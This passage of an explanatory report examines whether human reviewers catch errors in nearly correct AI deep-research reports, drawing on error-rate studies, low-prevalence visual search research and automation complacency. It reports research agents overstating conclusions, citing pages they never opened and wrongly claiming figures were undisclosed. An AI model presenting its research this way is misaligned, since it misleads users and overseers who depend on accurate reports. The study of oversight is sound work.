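# Can human reviewers reliably catch errors in nearly correct AI research reports?

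## What a nearly correct research report is and what checking it involves

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches many sources by itself and writes a long, fluent report with many citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and Alibaba all offer one. People use these agents for market studies, literature reviews, medical questions and other work that would take a person hours. In a nearly correct report, most of the claims are right and a few are wrong, but the wrong ones look just like the right ones. A claim here is one checkable statement, usually a sentence. Anyone who wants to rely on the report has to check it, and the value of that check depends on how many of the wrong claims a human reviewer finds.

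### How the agent builds a report

Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, divide the agent's work into three stages. The system first asks the user questions until the request is clear (interaction), then plans, searches and reads (investigation), and finally writes up what it found (synthesis). The resulting report can be a lot to check. They counted each claim once for every source cited for it and found an average of 109 claim–source pairs per report for OpenAI's agent, 117 for Alibaba's Qwen, 78 for Google's Gemini and 25 for Perplexity's.

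In many systems, several AI agents share this work, and errors can enter at each handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare the process to a game of telephone in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. A searcher reduces web pages to snippets or summaries, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. The orchestrator may therefore be working from notes on summaries of the pages.

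They sampled sentences from each agent in three open-source systems and had an AI judge check each one against that agent's inputs. In AI-Q, a system from the chip maker Nvidia, the error rate was 3.8% for snippets copied word for word from one page, 62% for summaries that drew on several pages, and 71% for the researcher's notes. These rates count missing citations as well as invented content, so they overstate how much was invented. Of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports, 84.7% began with the orchestrator, at the last step. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning content with no support in its inputs, and the rest were citation mistakes. The AI judge matched human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the pattern makes a reviewer's job harder, because most errors start where several notes are merged into one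 sentence, and the finished report doesn't show how they were merged.

### Kinds of error, and what each asks of a reviewer

The easiest error to find is a reference whose link doesn't work. The reviewer clicks the link and, if it fails, looks for the page in a web archive to see whether it was removed or never existed. A program can do the same. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own citations, which brought the share of non-working links below 1% for all three. Checking whether a link works does little to establish whether the claim it supports is true.

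All the other kinds are silent errors, which set off no visible warning. In the most common kind, the source is real and on topic but does not support the claim. For instance, a cited page on a country's electricity use exists, but the report's figure is not on it or belongs to another year. To catch this, the reviewer has to open the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, number by number. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that leading models' links worked at least 94% of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but those pages supported far fewer of the claims. More searching reduced this support. When they raised the limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although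 the links stayed as good as before.

A reviewer can read the source carefully and still miss a wrong inference, because the source contains the facts the agent used and the error is in what the agent concluded from them. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write memos on 30 companies from official filings, then checked the claims against the same filings. Some memos treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing. Others took sales figures from the filings but miscalculated the growth rate. For two of the four agents, faulty growth calculations made up more than a fifth of all contradicted claims. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to redo the calculation or know the subject well enough to notice that two similar terms differ.

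Dropped qualifiers are even harder to catch. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the word "smoothing" for conclusions that are stronger or broader than their evidence. In one example, an agent writing a report on AI image generators concluded that one design looked more promising than designs built around Stable Diffusion, a well-known family of models. A paper cited in the report supports this, since human judges preferred images from Emu3, which uses the favoured design, to those from a Stable Diffusion model. But a table in the same paper shows Emu3 scoring lower on an automatic test, and other papers in the report's reference list contain results that limit the conclusion further.

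A reviewer who opens the Emu3 paper, finds the human preference result and ticks the claim has checked the citation in the normal way but missed the error. To catch it, the reviewer must look for evidence against the claim across the report's cited sources, including those the sentence does not cite. The agent may not have read that widely itself. One of the systems tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

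A reviewer can't find omissions by checking a report's citations. To notice one, the reviewer must already know the literature or search it again, which is close to repeating the research. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, could measure omissions because they used the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic surveys of medical evidence, as an answer key. They split each conclusion into single facts and counted how many of the review's facts the agent's answer covered and how many of the agent's facts the review supported. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, reached 0.337 when it could not look up the Cochrane review itself. That score reflects both omissions and unsupported statements, and even specialists can disagree about whether a statement is supported, as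 two experts agreed on only 69% of the agents' facts.

An omission can also turn into a false claim. In the study by Luo and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote in three sections of a memo on the retailer Home Depot that comparable sales growth was "not disclosed", although the earnings release gives it as 0.8%. To check a claim that something is absent, a reviewer must search the whole filing, because there is no specific passage to compare the claim with.

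### Measured error rates

Published rates range from about 1% to over 90%, mostly because researchers count different things. The first four rows of this table cover whole documents, while the last covers only a report's main conclusions, which are its riskiest claims.

| What was counted | Systems | Date and source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in investment memos | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, qwen3.8-flash | November 2026, Luo and colleagues | 1.2–1.8% of claims contradicted by filings; 37–41% of memos with at least one |
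| All cited claims in web research reports | 11 leading models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026, Onweller and colleagues | 23–61% without clear support in the cited page |
| All claim–source pairs in deep research reports | OpenAI, Perplexity, Gemini and Qwen agents | October 2025, Fan and colleagues | 29–45% without full support |
| All links | 10 older systems, among them OpenAI's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agents | April 2026, Rao and colleagues | 5–18% did not open; 3–13% apparently never existed |
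| Main conclusions only | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini Deep Research | October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues | Materially overstated: 25–27% (Sol), 45–54% (Opus), 85–93% (Gemini) |

The first two rows differ in what they count as an error. Luo and colleagues counted a claim as wrong only if the filings contradicted it. Onweller and colleagues failed every claim that the cited page didn't clearly support, even if the claim was true. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which probably failed some sentences the citation wasn't meant to cover. The 23–61% is therefore the rate of poorly supported claims, and the rate of false claims must be lower, perhaps much lower.

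The 1.2–1.8% figure, however, comes from favourable conditions and looks optimistic for a report researched on the open web. The agents were given the right documents, did no web searching and wrote only about 1,000 words. Between 5% and 11% of their claims were checkable in principle but could not be settled from the filings, and none of these counted as errors. When people rechecked 200 of the contradicted claims, they confirmed that 188 were errors. The number of errors the automatic verifier missed is unknown, because the paper still has placeholders for the results of the audit meant to measure it.

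Late-2026 models make fewer factual errors, but most figures show only how they compare with earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document from August, GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported "substantially fewer factual errors" for GPT-6 Astra than for Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that Astra hallucinated half as much as Sol on a knowledge test. OpenAI's comparisons use chat prompts chosen for difficulty, including many on which earlier models had failed.

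OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports an absolute error rate for an older model, GPT-5-thinking (2025), with 4.5% of its claims incorrect. The later cuts can't simply be applied to that rate to get a figure under 1%, because the prompts and the comparison models changed at each step. The rate also describes short chat answers, not research reports.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested full reports from very recent systems in November. On a 100-point scale for the quality of evidence, GPT-6 in ChatGPT Deep Research scored 86, Claude Opus 5 scored 70 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These scores are grades, so an 86 does not mean that 14% of the claims were wrong. The evaluation also checked only selected claims against outside sources. The scores do suggest that recent systems still differ a great deal in how well they support their claims.

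### One report with 200 claims

Suppose a report contains 200 claims and 1% of them are wrong. That 1% is the error prevalence, the share of checked items that are actually wrong. It is slightly better than the rates in the investment memos. The report then contains two errors on average, though any particular report may have none, or five. If each claim has the same chance $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a report of $n$ claims contains at least one error is

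$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

Now suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the report. That share is the detection rate. The miss rate, the share of errors that the reviewer passes as correct, is 40%. An escaped error is one that is still in the report when someone uses it. Each claim now has a 0.4% chance of being an escaped error, so the chance that a 200-claim report contains at least one is $1-0.996^{200}$, or about 0.55. Out of 1,000 such reports, about 866 have at least one error before review and about 551 still have one afterward.

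The reviewer will also raise false alarms by marking some correct claims as wrong. With about 198 correct claims, even a 5% false alarm rate produces about ten false alarms, while the reviewer catches 1.2 real errors on average. Someone then has to look into about eleven flags to fix roughly one mistake.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which isn't quite true of real errors. For the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen agents, it predicts that 43–47% of memos contain a contradicted claim, and 40–41% did. For Codex it predicts 68%, but only 37% did. Codex's errors were clustered, with about three in each affected memo, and a third of them were false statements that a figure was not disclosed. For a given prevalence, clustering leaves more reports free of errors but puts more errors in the others. The 87% and 55% are therefore better read as high estimates for reports with 1% of claims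 wrong. They also don't distinguish minor errors, such as a wrong date in a footnote, from serious ones, such as a wrong sign on the main result.

The reviewer in this example is reliable if that means catching most errors, since the detection rate is 60%. But more than half of the reports still contain an error after review, so the reviewer is not reliable if the word means that a reviewed report is probably free of errors. This second standard is far stricter for long documents. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors still leaves at least one in 18% of these reports, and getting that down to 5% takes a detection rate of about 97%. Whether reports meet this standard depends as much on the agent's error rate as on the reviewer. If only one claim in 10,000 were wrong, 98% of 200-claim reports would be free of errors without any review.

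## Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

Real reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, unlike the reviewer in the 200-claim example, who caught 60% however rare they were. People looking for weapons in suitcases or tumours on X-rays miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If this also holds for research reports, reviewers will get worse at catching an agent's remaining errors as the agent makes fewer of them.

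### Evidence from laboratories, a phone game and a clinic

The best-known demonstration is a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Observers searched displays of objects, somewhat like the contents of a scanned suitcase, and reported whether each display contained a target. They had unlimited time and received feedback on their answers. The researchers varied how often a target appeared. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013).

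Observers still missed fewer targets in total when targets were rare. Out of 1,000 displays, they would miss 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and 3 of 10 at 1%. Targets became 50 times rarer, but missed targets became only about 12 times rarer. A lower error rate still helps the reader of a report, but less than it would if the reviewer's detection rate stayed constant.

In 2007 Wolfe and a larger team found the effect again when people searched simulated X-rays of baggage for guns and knives. The 2005 displays had produced almost no false alarms, so it was hard to tell whether observers had become worse at seeing targets or only more reluctant to report them. The baggage images were harder and produced more false alarms. From the pattern of misses and false alarms, the team concluded that observers had become more reluctant to report targets.

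Some targets are far rarer than one in a hundred. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) analysed records from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players search simulated X-rays of bags for 78 kinds of forbidden item. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that, over about 200 million searches, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The detection rate varied with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each halving of the frequency lowered it by roughly the same number of percentage points. The game's makers decided which items were rare, so some of the gap may exist because the rare items were harder to see or because players had barely learned to recognise them.

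Players apparently responded to how often each kind of forbidden item appeared, not just to how often a bag contained any forbidden item. Reviewers of research reports could have the same problem. If 1% of claims are wrong, a particular kind of error, such as a false statement that a company did not disclose a figure, may affect only one claim in several hundred.

The strongest evidence from professionals at work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic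 and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though a difference of that size could be chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, and people may look harder when they know they are being scored. Evans and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the clinic cases seemed to involve real patients and should have motivated the readers more. They also point to an earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003), in which changing the prevalence did not affect how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases. But when Gur's team reanalysed those data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with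 prevalence. Overall accuracy can therefore stay the same while the mix of misses and false alarms changes.

Checking IDs is closer to reviewing a report, because the checker compares two things and decides whether they match. *When experience does not promote expertise* finds that security professionals also fail to spot fake IDs when fakes are rare.

### A stricter standard for calling something wrong

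A reviewer's miss rate depends on how well they can tell wrong claims from correct ones and on how much evidence they want before calling a claim wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Let $x$ be the suspicion a reviewer feels after checking a claim. Correct claims arouse some suspicion too, because sources round their figures or word things differently. In the standard model, $x$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for correct claims and $d'$ for wrong ones. The distance $d'$ is the reviewer's sensitivity, and a reviewer with $d'=0$ can only guess.

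The reviewer flags a claim when $x$ is above some cut-off $k$. If $\Phi$ gives the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a point, then

$$\text{miss rate}=\Phi(k-d'), \qquad \text{false alarm rate}=1-\Phi(k).$$

A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms and more misses. The best cut-off depends on the error prevalence $p$, the cost of a miss $C_M$ and the cost of a false alarm $C_F$. For a claim exactly at the best cut-off, flagging it and passing it have the same expected cost:

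$$p\,C_M\,\phi(k-d')=(1-p)\,C_F\,\phi(k),$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve. The ratio $\phi(k-d')/\phi(k)$ equals $e^{d'k-d'^2/2}$, so taking logarithms and solving for $k$ gives

$$k^*=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\!\left[\frac{(1-p)\,C_F}{p\,C_M}\right].$$

The midpoint between the two curves is $d'/2$. Everything after the plus sign is the criterion, $c$, which measures how far the cut-off lies from that midpoint. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one favours passing claims as correct.

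For a reviewer with $d'=2$, the formula gives these results:

| Error prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When 1% of claims are wrong and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the ideal reviewer misses 90% of the errors, because a suspicious-looking claim is still much more likely to be correct than wrong. In a report with 198 correct claims and two wrong ones, review reduces the average number of mistakes (misses plus false alarms) only from 2.0 to 1.9.

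The last row shows what happens when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio exactly offsets the 99 to 1 odds that a claim is correct, so the criterion returns to neutral. The reviewer now catches 1.7 of the two errors on average but also flags about 31 correct claims. The extra flags are worthwhile if each takes a few minutes to check and a missed error could spoil a large investment or a treatment decision, but not if the error is a misdated footnote. A reviewer who has never been told how serious a miss would be may adopt a standard suited to minor errors, and will then miss most of the serious ones too.

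Better evidence helps reviewers catch errors more than a better attitude does. When 1% of claims are wrong and misses and false alarms count equally, doubling $d'$, the measure of how well a reviewer can tell wrong claims from correct ones, from 2 to 4 cuts an ideal reviewer's miss rate from 90% to about 20%, with fewer than one false alarm per thousand correct claims. Reviewers would raise $d'$ by opening the source and comparing the numbers instead of judging whether a sentence sounds right.

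People shift in the direction that the formula predicts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets became rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ detectably. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often happens when weak results go unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

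### Giving up the search sooner

Rarity also encourages people to stop searching before they have looked at the target, in which case it doesn't matter how strict their standard is. Someone searching a display has to decide when to give up and answer "nothing here". The person tends to give up slightly sooner after that answer proves right and to slow down after it proves wrong. When targets are rare, nearly every "nothing here" is right, so searches get shorter until they often end before the person would have found a target.

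Wolfe and Van Wert combined the two causes in a model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to identify a target and one for how long the person searches before quitting. Caruso and colleagues describe this model as a leading account of the low-prevalence effect. Eye-tracking studies support both parts. People often never look directly at the rare targets they miss, and when they do look at a rare target, they are more likely to reject it than they are to reject a common one.

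Both effects could occur in report review, although these studies did not measure them there. A reviewer who has checked 40 citations and found them all sound might stop early on the next one, skimming the source for a matching phrase without reaching the table that contradicts the claim. A reviewer who has adopted a stricter standard for calling something an error might read the table, notice that the figure is slightly different, and decide that the agent must have used another rounding or another year.

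Early stopping is probably not the whole explanation, because attempts to make people search longer have mostly failed to fix the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review several of these failures in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. Neither did using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, although this did not make them search more thoroughly either.

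### Are the misses only hasty key presses?

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) proposes a much less worrying explanation. After hundreds of displays without a target, people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key. When a target does appear, they may see it but press the key before they can stop themselves. Because the mistake is in the key press, people should be able to correct it if they get the chance.

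Twenty adults searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half of them had an extra key that reversed their previous answer. People without the key missed 10% of tools when 50% of displays contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. People with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences between these rates were no longer statistically significant. Before their corrections were counted, they had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the other group. They used the key almost entirely to fix misses.

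Signal detection figures can't settle this dispute. In the group without the correction key, the average miss and false alarm rates imply a sensitivity of about 3.7 at both 50% and 2% prevalence, and a criterion that rose from about 0.6 to 1.4 as prevalence fell. A stricter standard for answering "present" would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of pressing "absent". The formula uses only the answers people gave, and people who had the correction key disagreed with some of their own answers.

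Hasty key presses can't explain the whole effect, though. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and they cited the Gur study as a sign that prevalence hardly mattered in radiology. But six years later, Evans and colleagues found their large difference in mammography, where a radiologist writes a report on each case and has plenty of time to reconsider.

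Madhavan and colleagues used a task with no "absent" key. Thirty-six students saw each X-ray image of a bag for up to four seconds and clicked only if they spotted a target. During training, students who saw targets in 20% of bags found 57% of them, while those who saw targets in half the bags found 75%. A habit of pressing "absent" can't explain this gap, but lack of practice might, because the 20% group had seen only 80 targets and the 50% group had seen 200. When both groups then searched bags at 20% prevalence, the gap narrowed, with the first group finding 72% of targets and the second 78%.

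Experiments with single images give clearer evidence of the cause. In the cell-labelling studies discussed below, each image shows one main cell, and the person decides whether it is abnormal. People didn't have to search, and in one study they had unlimited time to answer, but they still missed more abnormal cells when these were rare. Early stopping and rushed key presses may add to the effect in fast searches, but a shift in judgment can produce it without them.

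A new account attributes many of the misses to boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls, with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays. After one in four displays, they were asked whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. On displays with a target, people's minds had wandered more often when targets were rare, and they missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Most of the best-fitting statistical models included no direct effect of prevalence.

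Dewis and colleagues don't claim that mind wandering explains everything, since the best models often fit only slightly better than the others. Their data on speed also suggest another cause. When no target was present, people answered more slowly if their minds were wandering but faster if targets were rare, so mind wandering can't explain the faster answers. Although the study used simple letters, its finding on mind wandering matters for report review because a reviewer's mind can easily drift while reading a source to confirm a claim that is almost certainly right. Trust in the AI and the reviewer's pay can also reduce effort.

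### When rarity makes people see more errors

Under some conditions, rarity has the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from clearly blue to clearly purple and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some of the purplish dots blue. Similarly, when clearly threatening faces or clearly unethical research proposals became rare, people judged more of the borderline ones to be threatening or unethical. In signal detection terms, this effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, is a lowering of the criterion, so people miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms.

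Whether rare targets lead to more misses or more false alarms seems to depend on feedback. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people searched for a T among Ls, with targets in 80% of displays in one part and 20% in another. The 106 people who were told after each answer whether it was right missed more targets when targets were rare, and stopped searching sooner on displays without one. Another 98 people did the same task without feedback, and for them rarity had no reliable effect on misses or search time but increased false alarms.

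The usual explanation is that people learn from feedback how common targets are. Someone who is repeatedly told that "absent" was correct learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, a run of "absent" answers could mean either that there are few targets or that the person is overlooking them. Someone who suspects they are overlooking targets will answer "present" on weaker evidence.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested this with a medical task, identifying blast cells, which are abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia. Both novices and medical professionals became more cautious about reporting blasts when these were rare and feedback was available, though the effect was smaller for professionals. Without feedback, rarity made little or no difference to either group. *How one block of trials influences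 the next* reports the same pattern for images of skin lesions, with at most a weak reversal when there was no feedback. People thus seem to widen vague categories such as "blue" considerably when examples are rare, but to do so only weakly or not at all in most diagnostic tasks.

People can also stay reluctant to report a target after targets stop being rare. Twelve of the novices in the study by Lyu and colleagues first did the part with feedback, which ended with a long run in which blasts were rare. They then started a part without feedback in which half the cells were blasts. Their criterion stayed near 0.9 throughout that stretch, although a neutral criterion would have been best if misses and false alarms were equally bad. A reviewer who has checked twenty clean reports could be similarly slow to adjust when a bad one arrives.

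Lyu and colleagues point out that people who already know targets are rare become cautious about reporting them even without feedback. A lack of feedback therefore may not protect report reviewers, who seldom learn whether they judged each claim correctly. The radiologists in the mammography study knew that few of their patients had cancer, and someone reviewing the output of a well-regarded AI agent similarly expects few errors.

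The kind of error probably matters too. A reviewer can get a clear answer by checking a growth rate against a filing, so expecting few mistakes gives them little reason to redefine "wrong". But there is no clear answer to whether a conclusion is "overstated". When clear overstatements become rare, a reviewer could start to flag ordinary differences in wording while still missing wrong figures elsewhere in the report.

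### When pooling judgments makes misses worse

When errors are rare, a majority vote among several reviewers can miss more of them than a single reviewer does. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first reanalysed laboratory data in which students labelled cell images as blasts or not. When 10% of the images were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed more, and the miss rate rose as the groups got larger. When 25% or 50% of the images were blasts, larger groups did better.

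The arithmetic is simple if reviewers err independently. If each catches an error with probability $q$, the chance that at least two out of three catch it is

$$q^3+3q^2(1-q).$$

A majority vote catches more errors than a single reviewer if each reviewer catches more than half of them, and fewer if each catches less than half. Three reviewers who each catch 60% of errors catch about 65% by majority vote, but three who each catch 30% catch only about 22%. Adding reviewers therefore strengthens whichever answer most of them already give. Rarity makes this worse because it biases all the reviewers toward missing errors, so their mistakes don't cancel out.

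Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. The 290 participants labelled images of cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback only on those. Blasts made up 20% of the known images for some participants and 50% for others, but 20% of the remaining images for everyone. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave the probability that the cell was a blast.

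Feedback on the images with known answers was enough to change how people labelled the others. When 20% of the known images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the images they had to label, with false alarms around 10–15%. When half of the known images showed blasts, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, although the images to be labelled were the same. They seem to have judged how common blasts were from the images that came with answers.

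Asking for probabilities helped once the researchers pooled the answers. With the 20% feedback, groups of nine missed 28% of blasts when members answered yes or no, and far fewer when the researchers averaged their probabilities. Yes-or-no answers don't record how unsure each person is. If nine people each think a cell is 40% likely to be a blast, they will all answer "no", and the unanimous vote won't reflect their doubt.

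The fewest misses with that feedback, about 9%, came from correcting the probabilities. The researchers compared people's estimates on the known images with the truth and fitted a correction of the form

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)}=\alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability, $f(p)$ the corrected one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers chosen to fit the data. They did this for each person and then again for the group average. The second correction did the work. Before it, in one example, about three quarters of the images with a group average between 29% and 43% were really blasts, and a cut-off at 50% would have passed them all as normal. Correcting individuals without correcting the group left people missing about 58% of blasts. With both corrections, false alarms were still only about 3%.

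A team reviewing reports could easily copy the first step by asking reviewers how likely each claim is to be wrong. If missed errors would do serious harm, the team could then investigate every claim rated above, say, 5%. The correction step is harder because it requires a set of claims that the team already knows to be true or false. Also, one in five images in the experiment showed a blast, so its 9% result is weak evidence of what would happen if one claim in a hundred were wrong.

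### Changing the question, or the expected number of targets

Another remedy changes what people have to decide. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues told people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was there, a method they call similarity search. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, normal instructions produced a strong low-prevalence effect, while similarity search produced no detectable effect.

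But people pick an item from every display, including the vast majority that contain no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was a target. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect returned at that step. Giving up the search too early can't easily explain these misses, because people had already picked the target as the most suspicious item and then rejected it.

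The equivalent for a report would be to ask reviewers for the weakest claim in each section instead of asking whether the section contains a mistake. This might get them to look at the right sentence, but they would still have to decide whether it is wrong, and the effect returned at that step.

A different approach is to make targets seem more common. Wolfe's team tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues spread 50 known targets through a block of 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which had a target. People found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

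However, when people searched for two different letters, that gain was mainly for the letter that appeared more often among the known targets. Anyone planting known errors in reports should expect the same. For example, practice on wrong dates may do little to help a reviewer notice a dropped qualifier.

### What carries over to research reports

None of these experiments varied the share of false claims in a written research report. Most used letters, bags, cells or X-rays and required one quick decision per image. Levari and colleagues used the material closest to written reports, research proposals, but people judged the proposals' ethics, not their accuracy, and became stricter when unethical proposals were rare. The size of the laboratory effect is therefore a poor guide to how much larger a share of errors a report reviewer will miss when 1% of claims are false than when 10% are.

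The shift in standard is the cause most likely to affect report review, because it doesn't depend on vision or speed. When errors are rare, anyone judging uncertain evidence has reason to demand more of it before calling something wrong. The effect should be small where the evidence is decisive, as when a source gives 0.8% and the report gives 8%. It should be larger for faulty inferences and dropped qualifiers, which can leave a careful reader unsure even after reading the source. Early stopping could also affect report review, since opening the next citation takes effort and usually reveals no error. The hasty key press probably matters least, because a reviewer who spends minutes on a claim can go back and change the verdict.

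How rare errors are depends on what the reviewer is looking for. Contradicted claims in the investment memos were slightly rarer than targets in most low-prevalence experiments, where the rate is 2–5%. Claims without clear support were far more common in the web research reports. A reviewer who checks whether the source clearly supports each claim will often find failures and has no reason to become complacent, but one who checks the same report only for false claims will find far fewer and should be more prone to the low-prevalence effect.

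## Why people check less as AI becomes more reliable

Reviewers can also miss errors because they don't look for them. Someone who found nothing wrong in an AI agent's last ten reports may open only five of the next report's fifty sources. If a claim misstates one of the other 45, even an expert at comparing claims with sources will miss the error. People check less partly because they come to trust the tool and partly because they gain little by checking work that is nearly always right.

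### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is psychologists' term for monitoring an automated system too loosely because it seems reliable. The classic evidence is a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people handled several tasks in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system sometimes failed, and participants were supposed to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one.

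When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the system's reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore seems to occur when other work competes for attention, as it usually does for someone reviewing a report between meetings. The experiment compared constant with varying reliability, not high with low, so it doesn't establish that people monitor a more reliable system less.

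*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice doesn't prevent this. The review treats complacency as closely related to automation bias, in which people accept a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook problems it doesn't point out.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how an AI's reliability affects how often people miss its errors. People searched for a T among Ls while a mock AI drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. In one experiment, the AI was right on 50% to 95% of the images. Correct output made the task easier even when the AI's accuracy was low, but people were less likely to notice errors when its accuracy was very high.

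Reliance on the boxes is plausibly part of the explanation. The low-prevalence effect could also play a role, with the AI's errors as the rare targets, but 60% of the images contained a T however accurate the AI was, and people received no feedback on their answers. In Cox's experiment with similar displays, people who received no feedback did not reliably miss more targets when targets were rarer, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

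People did much worse when the AI had overlooked a T than when it had put a box around an L, because they had to search the whole image for an overlooked T instead of checking a marked spot. Omissions in a research report cause the same difficulty. People caught somewhat more of the overlooked Ts when the researchers told them that images without a T were the most important ones to classify correctly.

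### Why pay for accuracy stops working

A reviewer who isn't complacent at all may still have little reason to check. Suppose the AI gets a claim wrong with probability $p$, and a reviewer who puts in effort $e$ catches and corrects an error with probability $q(e)$. The final claim is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so the final accuracy is

$$A(e)=1-p\,[1-q(e)]=1-p+p\,q(e).$$

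A reviewer's effort improves a report's final accuracy only by catching errors, so it helps less when there are fewer errors to catch. If careful reading raises the detection rate from 20% to 60%, final accuracy rises by 4 percentage points when 10% of claims are wrong, but by only 0.4 points when 1% are.

Now suppose the reviewer earns $R$ for each claim that turns out correct, and effort costs them $c(e)$ in time and tedium. They will add effort until a little more of it costs as much as it earns:

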